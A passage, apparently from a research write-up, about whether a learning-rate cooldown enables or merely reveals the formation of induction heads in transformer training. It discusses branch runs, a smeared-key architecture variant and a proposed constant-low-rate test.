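| Branch from 5 billion | 3.7 billion | 5.33 billion | 5.33 billion |
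| Branch from 8 billion | 3.7 billion | 8.53 billion | 8.53 billion |

The two early branches count against the cooldown triggering the stage, because their learning rates fall just as far as in the later branches and the stage does not appear. The constant run and the three later branches alone would have suggested that it does. The cooldown could still be revealing induction heads that formed shortly before 4 billion tokens. If averages of constant-rate checkpoints from 5 and 8 billion tokens show no induction heads either, the stage is more likely enabled than revealed.

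Changing only the architecture could be misleading. Smeared keys do the previous-token head's job from the start, but the onset in the cosine run would stay at 4.0 billion tokens because the learning rate is still too high before then. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that the stage doesn't depend on structure. Repeating the early branches with smeared keys would correct this mistake, because the heads would now form at 2.13 and 3.20 billion tokens. If masking the texts that help the previous-token head form delays it to 4.5 billion tokens, the cosine onset should also move to 4.5 billion.

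None of these runs shows whether the rate has to be falling for the heads to form or only has to be low. Another branch from 5 billion tokens could test this by dropping the rate to 0.0005 at once and holding it there. If the heads form, a low rate is enough. The analysis by Gong and colleagues also uses one cut followed by a constant low rate, so their hard feature can be learned without a rate that keeps falling.
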